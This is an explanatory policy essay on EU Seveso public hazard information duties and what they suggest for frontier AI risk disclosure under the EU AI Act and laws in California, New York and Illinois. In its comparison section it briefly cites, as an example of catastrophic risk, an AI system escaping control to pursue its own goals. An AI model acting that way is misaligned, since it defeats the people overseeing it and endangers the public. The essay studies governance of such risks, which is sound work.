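# Public information duties for major industrial accidents and their lessons for frontier AI risk disclosure

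## Where public hazard information duties come from

A public hazard information duty is a legal obligation to tell people near a dangerous activity what could go wrong, how they would hear of an accident and what they should then do. The best-known example in the European Union applies to sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as refineries, chemical plants and warehouses. Three directives built up this duty, in 1982, 1996 and 2012. They are called the Seveso directives, after an Italian town that suffered a toxic release in 1976, and together they make up the Seveso regime. The directive now in force, Seveso III, covers about 11,000 sites, according to *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026).

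An EU directive binds the member states, and each government writes the rules into its own law. Under Seveso III, an "establishment" is a site that holds enough dangerous material to be covered by the rules. Upper-tier establishments hold more than lower-tier ones, and their operators have more duties, including a safety report showing the authority that they have identified their major-accident hazards and have them under control. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, also gives the public rights to environmental information, whether or not they live near a hazardous site. The EU and some American states have recently begun to require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to disclose risks publicly. The chemical rules are an older attempt at a similar task and have long been debated and revised.

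### The release at Seveso

At 12:37 on Saturday 10 July 1976, a bursting disc, a plate that breaks under excess pressure, ruptured on a reactor at the ICMESA chemical plant in Meda, north of Milan. A white cloud drifted off the site for about twenty minutes, according to *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The reactor made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of herbicides. The cloud also carried TCDD, a dioxin that many scientists then ranked among the most toxic man-made chemicals, and contaminated a densely populated strip about six kilometres long and one wide. The neighbouring town of Seveso, with 17,000 people, was the worst affected.

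Before the Seveso disaster, nobody in the town had seen the plant as a threat. It had been there for thirty years, and the mayor recalled only occasional complaints about smells. *Seveso*, a study of the disaster and its aftermath by De Marchi, Funtowicz and Ravetz, reports that local and regional authorities knew little more than residents did about the processes and substances inside. Chemical companies knew much more. Trichlorophenol production had already led to accidents at Monsanto in 1949, BASF in 1953, Dow in 1960, Phillips Duphar in 1963 and Coalite in 1968, and workers had fallen ill. After its accident, Dow enclosed its new reactor in a second safety vessel. De Marchi and colleagues think such a vessel would probably have prevented the Seveso disaster.

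A second failure of information followed the release. *A moral paradox*, a later part of the same study, describes it day by day. On 11 July ICMESA's managers told local authorities that a cloud of herbicide harmful to agriculture, possibly containing other toxic substances, had escaped, and asked them to warn the population. The next day residents were told not to eat vegetables from their gardens. By 14 July children had skin symptoms and small animals were dying. The same day, according to the parent company, Roche, the technical director of Givaudan, which owned ICMESA, told his counterpart at the plant that samples contained traces of TCDD. Two days later, with thirteen children in hospital, ICMESA's managers showed officials maps of concentrations that they judged to be below the danger threshold, and claimed not to know what the substance was.

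Givaudan admitted the dioxin to local authorities on 19 July. (According to Roche, ICMESA announced it two days earlier.) The mayor of Seveso first heard the word "dioxin" on 20 July, ten days after the release, from a television journalist, and officials decided to keep the news out of a meeting at the town hall that evening. Soldiers and local authorities moved the first 225 people out on 26 July. The evacuation later grew to 730 people, and doctors eventually counted 193 cases of chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease. At the fiftieth anniversary, Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, spoke of the company's "culpable delay in providing information" (ANSA, 2026).

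De Marchi and colleagues consider what would have changed if the later directive had already been in force in July 1976. They expect that the dioxin would have come to light without the ten-day delay and that a faster evacuation would have reduced exposure. They doubt that residents would have suffered less from dread, the sight of dying animals or the stigma attached to the town's products. They also suggest that the directive could have made recovery harder. Roche accepted blame early and offered compensation quickly, which helped the community recover, whereas a company that had met every regulation might have listened to its lawyers and denied liability. This is a thought experiment, and the part about liability is a guess about how one firm would have behaved. The part about timing has better support, because the chronology shows that the company had information that officials lacked.

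### The duty grows, 1982 to 2012

European governments began discussing common rules before the Seveso accident, after an explosion at the Nypro plant in Flixborough, England, in 1974. In both cases, the operator had changed the plant or its processes in ways that made it less safe and had not told the authorities responsible for public health. The European Commission, which drafts European law, proposed a directive in July 1979, and the Council, where national governments vote, adopted it in June 1982. The directive was meant to protect people and to keep competition fair by preventing careless operators from gaining an advantage in countries with lenient rules.

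*Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982) dealt with the public in a single short article. Article 8 required member states to ensure that people liable to be affected by a major accident at a larger site were informed "in an appropriate manner" of the safety measures and the correct behaviour to adopt. The directive did not require this information to be repeated or updated. Read strictly, it did not require a description of the hazard either, so a government could have told residents to shut their windows without naming the gas. Operators had to give the authorities much fuller information, including what a substance might turn into under foreseeable abnormal conditions. But the authorities could use that information only for the purpose they had requested it for, and Commission officials could not disclose it, although a member state could still publish information about itself.

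De Marchi and colleagues call this a "need to know" principle, weaker than the "right to know" of American law, because the authorities decide what people need. Even so, it was new, because until then European safety law had at most entitled workers to such information. Article 8 met strong resistance and long delays in implementation.

Disasters at Bhopal, Mexico City and Basle during the 1980s led the Council of the European Communities to rewrite Article 8 in *Council Directive 88/610/EEC* (1988). People at risk now had to receive the information "without their having to request it", and governments had to repeat and update it at appropriate intervals and make it available to the public at large. A new annex listed eleven items, including the dangerous substances on the site, the nature of the hazards and their potential effects on the population and the environment. The Council added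 the hazards on the grounds that people need to know them, as well as the measures to take, to limit the consequences of an accident, and did not appeal to a citizen's right to information for its own sake.

In 1996, the Council of the European Union replaced the 1982 directive with *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), known as Seveso II, which reversed the earlier rule on secrecy. Authorities had to make information available to anyone who asked, though national law could protect public security, trade secrets and several other interests. Safety reports and inventories of dangerous substances became open to the public, and operators needed the authority's approval to withhold part of a safety report. Residents gained a say in plans for new upper-tier sites, certain modifications and building around existing sites, and governments had to consult the public on emergency plans for the surrounding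 area. Information for people at risk had to be reviewed every three years and reissued at least every five. The directive also counted a substance as present if it might form when an operator lost control of a process, as the dioxin that fell on Seveso had.

The Council said it made these changes to promote access to environmental information, a subject on which the Community had already legislated in 1990. The changes came two years before the Aarhus Convention, so the convention cannot explain them. De Marchi and colleagues say the first Seveso directive opened the way for the 1990 law and others. Chemical safety regulation and the wider movement for open environmental records seem to have influenced each other.

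In September 2001 an explosion at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse, France, killed about thirty people. The European Parliament and Council cited it as a reason to amend Seveso II in *Directive 2003/105/EC* (2003), along with a cyanide spill at Baia Mare in Romania and a fireworks disaster at Enschede in the Netherlands. In response to Toulouse, the directive added reject and returned ammonium nitrate to the list of regulated materials. It also expanded the public information duty, requiring that information go out regularly, and to every establishment serving the public, such as schools and hospitals, as well as to individuals. But it made access to the inventory of substances subject to the confidentiality exceptions and limited a new Commission database of sites to authorised users. The preamble gives no specific reason for these restrictions.

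In 2012 the European Parliament and Council replaced Seveso II with Seveso III (*Directive 2012/18/EU*). The European Commission had argued in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)781* (2010) that better public information would bring the regime more into line with Aarhus. The largest change concerned smaller sites, because Seveso II had required only upper-tier establishments to inform the public. Article 14 of Seveso III (*Information to the public*) requires a public hazard statement for every establishment, with contents set by Annex V, and the statement must be permanently available, including electronically.

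The text became more restrictive on one point, public access to the safety report. In 1996 member states had to ensure that the report "is made available to the public", but since 2012 the public can have it "upon request". Where confidentiality applies, people receive an amended report, which may be a non-technical summary. The practical loss may be small, because a government could already have met the 1996 wording by keeping the report in an office for inspection, but the new wording leaves it to citizens to ask.

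### Three channels and what each is for

By 2012 the regime had settled into three ways of getting information to people, and they differ most in who has to act first.

| Channel | What it carries under Seveso III | Which sites | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published to all | The public hazard statement, permanently available | All | The reader, who looks for it |
| Sent to those at risk | Safety measures and what to do in an accident, at least every five years | Upper-tier | The operator or the authority, as national law decides |
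| Released on request | The safety report and the inventory of substances, less any confidential parts | Upper-tier | The person who asks |

*Good Practice Report* (Struckl and Wood, 2024), a guide for inspectors published by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, calls information published to everyone "passive" because it reaches only people who use the source. Information sent to people at risk without their asking is active. People can also request more than the two documents in the table. The Centre's *Information to the public and Major Accident Hazards*, a discussion paper for the same inspectors, notes that many people think first of Article 14 and Annex V, but other provisions also give the public access to information.

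Public hazard information serves three aims that are easy to confuse. The oldest is protective behaviour, which requires that a family near a plant know what the siren means and whether to go indoors. A short leaflet can achieve this without telling the family how well the company maintains its valves. The second is the right to know, which an authority respects by handing over a requested document, even if the person who asked never acts on it. The third is public control of decisions, which requires more than the other two because people need the information while a choice is still open and a procedure in which their view counts. Seveso III attaches such a procedure to planning. The European Parliament's summary of the directive describes an early opportunity for the public concerned to comment on new establishments, significant modifications and developments nearby.

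A duty can serve one of these aims and fail another. An online statement may satisfy a journalist but never reach a pensioner living next to the site, and a safety report of several hundred pages is useless in an emergency. *Risk communication, public participation and the Seveso II directive*, which draws on research in seven British communities, also distinguishes the need for information from the right to it. It concludes that communication has to be a long-term process in which officials listen to how residents reason about risk, so a leaflet every five years is not enough.

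Struckl and Wood add a more awkward aim, which is to reassure the community that the operator understands the risks and manages them properly. Accurate information may reassure people who live near a well-run plant, but it ought to alarm those who live near a badly run one. An authority that judges disclosure by how calm people feel afterwards therefore has a reason to prefer vague statements. This makes reassurance a poor test of a disclosure duty, even if officials reasonably hope for it.

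### Frontier AI and the limits of the comparison

Like major industrial accidents, the frontier AI risks that concern lawmakers are rare and potentially very large. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples an AI system that escapes control to pursue its own goals and a stolen system used to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The EU's AI Act calls large-scale dangers of this sort systemic risks. The paper stresses that such risks can arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, before any customer sees it. Similarly, the danger at ICMESA was inside the plant, and the town knew nothing about it.

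Three features of frontier AI strain the comparison.

- Many of its risks are diffuse: they have no bounded group of exposed people, and often those people could do nothing to protect themselves. If a criminal used a model to attack hospital computers, the patients could be in any country.
- The technology is dual-use, meaning that one capability serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software helps the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them.
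- Some of the relevant facts are capability-sensitive, so that publishing them could itself raise the risk. A report that gave the exact wording that defeats a model's safeguards would tell the public something important and tell misusers how to do it.

Chemical sites share some of these difficulties. Seveso II allowed operators to ask to keep parts of a safety report confidential for reasons of public security. The exposed population at Seveso was also hard to identify. Officials first marked out about 15 hectares for evacuation, then 71.8, then 108, and health monitoring eventually covered an area with 220,000 inhabitants. Still, they could map these areas starting from the factory, while for many AI risks nobody can draw even an initial boundary around the people exposed.

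Scholars have often looked to older hazardous industries, mostly nuclear technology, for lessons about AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons from the nuclear field, on subjects from arms races to domestic safety regulation. Hatz accepts critics' point that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, but argues that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, widen the range of policies that people take seriously and show which policies would fail for AI, including some that succeeded in the nuclear field.

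The works in Hatz's review disagree about secrecy. By one account, Leó Szilárd, a physicist who tried to keep fission research out of print before the atomic bomb existed, had limited or ambiguous success. Another work points to the Soviet spies who got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. A third argues that secrecy can damage deliberation within organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. All of this concerns secrets between scientists and states, and it offers little guidance on what a company should tell the people it puts at risk.

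Kierans and colleagues come closer to that question. They compare frontier AI with nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity, and argue that fuller safety documentation would help regulators and reduce the legal exposure of responsible developers. They warn that before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japanese nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while procedures remained formally correct. They concede that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear compared with those of a reactor. Their recommendations address policymakers, standards bodies and industry, but give no role to the public, such as people who receive safety leaflets because they live near a hazardous site.

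Hatz's review covers only nuclear precedents, and none of the four industries Kierans and colleagues examine is chemical manufacturing. Neither work tests how duties like those in Article 14 would carry over to AI. Any judgement about this must be inferred from the text of the rules and their record at chemical sites, so it deserves less confidence than findings about the chemical sites themselves.

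Two invented cases help keep such inferences concrete. In the first, a company stores 15 tonnes of chlorine and 90 tonnes of other acutely toxic substances, which can kill or seriously injure after a single brief exposure, at one site near a town. In the second, a developer with annual revenue of 2 billion dollars has trained a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, thirty times the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Whether the chemical company's neighbours must receive information without asking depends on the site's tier, which in turn depends on how the law adds the two quantities together. The developer's model is clearly very large, but the developer has no neighbours in the same sense, so anyone who wanted to send out a leaflet would first have to decide who should receive it.

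## What frontier AI developers must disclose today

Four laws require frontier developers to disclose something about the risks of their models, but only two are in force as of December 2026. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's law starts in two steps, in 2027 and 2028. All four regimes rely on a safety framework, which sets out how the developer assesses and limits severe risks, and a model report on each new model. In the EU, both documents come from a voluntary code under the Act. The regimes differ in how much the public can read and how much only a public authority can see.

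### The European Union

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The company must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must tell businesses that build the model into their own products what the model can and cannot do. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. That summary is the only document in Article 53 meant for the general public, and it is more useful to copyright holders than to people concerned about accidents.

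Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models against theft and intrusion. Article 55 does not require them to publish anything.

The detailed requirements are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the code can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following the code, while a company that does not sign has to prove compliance another way. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and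 security, and Meta is not on the list.

That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, reproduces online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a framework that describes the developer's risk tiers, explains why it considers a given level of risk acceptable, and outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier. The framework must also estimate when the developer expects to build a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. The developer notifies the AI Office of the framework and reports to it on each model's risks and safeguards. It must also keep further records, including a detailed account of its evaluations and their results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and the AI Office can request them.

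Measure 10.2 of the code covers what signatories publish. They publish a summarised version of their framework and of each model report, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard if published. The summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but the measure doesn't specify what the summary of a framework must include. So a developer's forecast of when its models will become more dangerous goes to the AI Office but may never reach the public. Signatories need not publish a report on a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model.

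How much companies must publish depends largely on the word "necessary", which can reasonably be read in at least two ways. On a broad reading, publication is nearly always necessary, because outside researchers can only find mistakes in a risk assessment they can read. On a narrow reading, it is rarely necessary, because the AI Office already has the full report and can act on it. The measure does not specify which reading applies or who decides, so the company makes the first decision. The 1988 Seveso amendment was also based on the usefulness of public information, but it did not let operators judge site by site whether the listed facts would help.

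The necessity condition was added during drafting. Under the first draft, of November 2024, signatories would normally publish their frameworks and reports, leaving out material that would add to the risk or reveal too much commercial information. The final text kept those exceptions but required only summaries, and only where publication is necessary.

The chairs who led the drafting wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", without linking either to Measure 10.2. One constraint is that Article 55 of the Act contains a duty to mitigate risk but no duty to publish, so a code that explains how to comply with it can ask for publication only as a means of mitigation. This is an inference from the structure of the law, and pressure from companies that wanted less publicity could also have produced the measure's wording.

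The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For the invented developer with revenue of 2 billion dollars, 3 per cent is 60 million dollars. Developers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The fines are for breaches of the Act, and it is still unclear whether a thin summary under Measure 10.2 would by itself be one.

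### California

*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires a large frontier developer to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, and the law contains no test of necessity. It reserves its heavier duties for developers above a revenue threshold. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the developer uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using its models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

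The state lets each developer set its own thresholds, but a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law. Outsiders can therefore judge the company against a fixed text. The company also has a reason to write loosely, since a vague commitment is harder to break. New York's legislators seem to have noticed this problem, as their version of the clause requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

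The second public document is a transparency report, due before or at the moment a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. For a frontier developer below the revenue threshold, the required contents are as follows:

- the developer's website and a way for a person to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

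A smaller developer can therefore comply by publishing a page that mentions no hazard, and the civil penalty clause applies only to large developers. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, which many AI companies already issue with a new model.

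Developers must publish these reports only for models they make available to others, not for models they use solely for their own work, however capable. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The office must limit access to staff who need the summaries, and the law exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, which ordinarily lets residents request government documents. The public can read how a company says it assesses these risks, because its framework must cover the subject, but it cannot see the results.

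California improves on Seveso in 1976 because a public authority should now hear in advance about a danger inside the company, but residents remain about as uninformed as they were then. The California legislature acknowledged that it was limiting the public's right of access and said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

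The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits, a way to shut models down completely, and safety measures before training began. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's focus on disclosure but dropped most of its controls on developers, as well as a requirement to disclose testing details. The maximum penalty is now 1 million dollars per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the invented developer, that is 0.05 per cent of a year's revenue.

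*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. The legislature's findings add public trust and accountability. These aims explain why the documents suit a legislator, a journalist or a rival's safety team but were not designed to help an ordinary person avoid harm.

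### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement that repealed the earlier text and borrowed most of California's law.

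Some summaries still in circulation describe the earlier version of New York's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, written before the rewrite, lists penalties of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones, along with a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, caps penalties at 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one, and does not include the ban.

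The published documents are the same as in California, a framework and a transparency report, but the state requires slightly more in private filings. Summaries of internal risk are due quarterly unless the state agrees to a different schedule. Before a large developer develops or operates a frontier model in the state, it must also file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

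Unlike California's emergency office, the New York office also has broad power to make rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), these rules could include additional publication requirements, for example on information after an incident. New York could therefore require more public documents without a new statute.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill that goes further than the other two. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement for an annual audit by an independent third party, which is much like a provision that California had dropped along with SB 1047. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date for the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules, and January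 2028 for the framework and audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate date for transparency reports. As worded, it therefore means developers must issue the reports from January 2027, a year before they must have the framework that the reports are supposed to follow.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report required in Illinois, a developer must post a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the full report. The auditor has access to unredacted material, but the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the same redacted copy as the public. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in developers' transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that others can check claims more easily. Its maximum penalties match New York's.

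*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against detailed technical standards, which can go out of date within months. It is a weaker reason to leave the contents of a public statement open, because what a model could help someone do, and how the developer knows, will remain relevant as the technology changes.

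The strictest state publication rule may in practice have effects well beyond that state. DWT argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere. Readers in Europe can also open a framework that California required a company to post, even if the company judged publication unnecessary under Measure 10.2. Their access then depends on California's law and on whether the federal government overrides it.

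### Federal proposals to replace the state laws

The federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating AI separately. After Congress failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that threatens to withhold federal funds from states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in states including Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order did not stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

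The most developed alternative is a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use. Large developers would still have to publish frameworks, but under federal law, and could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A document from Trahan's office described the three state frontier laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the new standards.

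On paper, the public would lose little of what it can read now, and the daily penalty would be a stronger threat than California's. Opponents of the draft worry more about its later effects. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said it would turn the current floor on state laws into a federal ceiling. While the ban lasted, a state could not, for example, add a duty to inform residents directly, at least if a court classed that duty as regulating development.

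In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute about a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law is worth having only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. In November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono expected the incoming Congress to want heavier regulation and the president to be ready to veto it. Neither heavier regulation nor a veto would necessarily end mandatory publication. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, citing the three state laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

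### The duties by channel

Of the three channels in Seveso III, the AI laws rely almost entirely on publication to everyone. They combine this with private filings to an authority.

None of the four regimes requires anyone to tell people at risk what a model could do to them or how they should respond. The two closest duties concern reporting by individuals to the company or the authorities. California and Illinois require developers to tell the employees who work on safety incidents about their whistleblower rights, and the EU code asks signatories to tell users and others where they can report a serious incident. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death, the state laws require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, which then decides whether to warn the public.

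People also have little power to obtain information by request. The transparency report must give them a way to contact the developer, but the developer has no duty to answer. All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from their public records laws. New York's exemption for the summaries appears to cite the wrong section of the Act, an error that a requester might try to exploit.

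AI risk is diffuse, which may explain why there are no leaflets. It does not explain why there is no right to request documents, because people who want the information come forward themselves. Legislators could have created such a right, but in the three states they closed off the records people would be most likely to request.

| Channel | EU (in force) | California (in force) | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) |
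|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published to all | Summary of training content; under the code, summarised framework and model reports where "necessary" | Framework; transparency report | Framework; transparency report; list of large developers | Framework; transparency report; redacted audit report and summary; list of large developers |
| Sent to people at risk | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
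| Released to the public on request | No right under the AI Act | No right against developers; incident and internal-risk reports exempt from records law | As in California | As in California, with unredacted audit reports also exempt |
| Filed with an authority | Framework and model reports; incident reports; further records if the AI Office asks | Internal-risk summaries; incident reports | Internal-risk summaries; incident reports; ownership and contact details | Internal-risk summaries; incident reports; ownership and contact details; redacted audit report |

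## Choosing who has to disclose

A disclosure law needs a rule for who must disclose, and the rule has to work before anyone knows where the next accident will happen. Seveso III bases its rule on the type and quantity of dangerous substances a site holds. The AI laws use the amount of computation needed to train a model, and California and New York also use the developer's revenue.

### Tonnage and the summation rule

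Annex I of Seveso III has one list of hazard classes, such as flammable gases or substances that poison people after a brief exposure, and another of 48 named substances or groups of substances. If a substance falls under both lists, its named entry applies. Most entries give two quantities. A site that reaches the smaller quantity is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the larger is upper-tier.

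The quantities are lower for more dangerous substances. They are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, 500 and 5,000 for methanol, and 2,500 and 25,000 for petrol and similar fuels. TCDD and related dioxins have a single figure of one kilogram. Operators must count the most they hold, or are likely to hold, at any one time.

These rules alone would let a company keep a dozen poisons on one site, each just under its own limit. The summation rule closes that gap. For each substance, the operator divides the quantity on site (q) by the upper-tier threshold (QU) and adds up the results. The site is upper-tier if

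q1/QU1 + q2/QU2 + q3/QU3 + … ≥ 1

The operator does this sum three times, once each for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. Any one of the three can put the site in the upper tier. The same calculation with the smaller thresholds determines whether the directive covers a site.

The invented chemical company has 15 tonnes of chlorine and 90 tonnes of other acutely toxic substances. Suppose the 90 tonnes all belong to class H2, which has thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes. Each stock alone would make the site lower-tier, and neither reaches its upper threshold. But the health sum is 15/25 + 90/200 = 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, so the site is upper-tier and people nearby must receive safety information without asking for it.

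With 13 tonnes of chlorine instead of 15, the sum would be 0.97 and the company would no longer have to give its neighbours that information. Operators therefore have a reason to reduce their stocks, which is good on the whole because less chlorine is less hazardous. But the thresholds apply to each establishment separately, so the company could also avoid the duty by moving the two tonnes to another depot, which would shift part of the danger there.

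Seveso III partly addresses hazards spread over several sites. Authorities must identify groups of establishments close enough for an accident at one to trigger or worsen an accident at another, which is called a "domino effect". The operators in such a group must exchange information and cooperate in informing the public.

Operators classify their own sites and then notify the authority. For a new site, they must do this before building or starting it up. They must state the substances, their quantity and physical form, the activity, and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. They must also report significant changes in quantity in advance. An inspector can check a notification against the tanks and delivery records.

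Article 4 of Seveso III allows exceptions only for whole substances, so an operator can't avoid the rules by arguing that its own chlorine is unusually safe. If a national government notifies the European Commission that a listed substance may be unable in practice to cause a major accident, the Commission must assess it.

### The sites covered and what a tier means to a neighbour

In 2022 the regime covered 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states, according to the European Commission's *The implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). About 43 per cent were upper-tier. Germany had 34 per cent of the total and France 11 per cent. The number in the same 27 countries had been 10,836 in 2018. (The Commission calls this a rise of 168, but its own totals differ by 223.)

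Many of these sites are not typical chemical plants. The largest categories were power generation and supply (15 per cent of sites), fuel storage (11 per cent), and wholesale and retail (9 per cent). A test based on tonnage can cover fuel depots and wholesalers' warehouses that a list of dangerous industries might have missed.

Tiers are less helpful to residents. A family living beside 24 tonnes of chlorine needs the same instructions as one living beside 25 tonnes, because both would have to recognise the alarm and get indoors. But only the family beside 25 tonnes is sure to be sent them. The other family can look up the site's published statement, but Struckl and Wood point out that the directive sets no fixed interval for updating a lower-tier site's statement.

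Upper-tier status doesn't guarantee that a site's neighbours are in danger. Authorities can excuse a site from having an emergency plan for the surrounding area, and the Commission reports that their most common reason is that the effects of an accident would stay within the site or pose no risk to health and the environment. The tiers are based on tonnage, which doesn't measure how far those effects would reach. Tonnage is a sensible way to decide which companies should write a long safety report, which is expensive and which only experts will read, but it is a poor way to decide which families get an inexpensive leaflet. A rule based on how far a toxic cloud could travel would work better for that.

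### Compute and revenue

The EU has roughly two tiers of duties for AI models. Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. The guidelines aren't binding, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes, but they indicate how regulators are likely to read the Act.

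Article 52 of the AI Act also requires developers to notify the regulator themselves. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the deadline can fall before a run is over, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. A developer should therefore estimate a run's total compute before starting it.

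In exceptional cases, the developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. This exception is more generous than the one in Seveso III because it lets a company argue for exempting its own product. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, using criteria in an annex to the Act. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide such a designation.

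California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and count the compute a developer spends on later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A company that has trained such a model is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer, with the fuller duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous year. New York's law applies only to models developed or operated in the state and exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

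The hypothetical developer, with a model trained using 3 × 10^26 operations and revenue of 2 billion dollars, is in the top tier everywhere. Its model exceeds the EU compute threshold and is at three times the state threshold, and its revenue is four times the revenue threshold. Small changes to the case show how the rules differ.

| Case | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 operations, revenue of $2 billion | Systemic risk | Large frontier developer |
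| Same model, revenue of $400 million | Systemic risk | Frontier developer, with lighter duties |
| 5 × 10^25 operations, revenue of $2 billion | Systemic risk | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^26 operations, revenue of $2 billion, model used only inside the company | Probably not covered | Large frontier developer |

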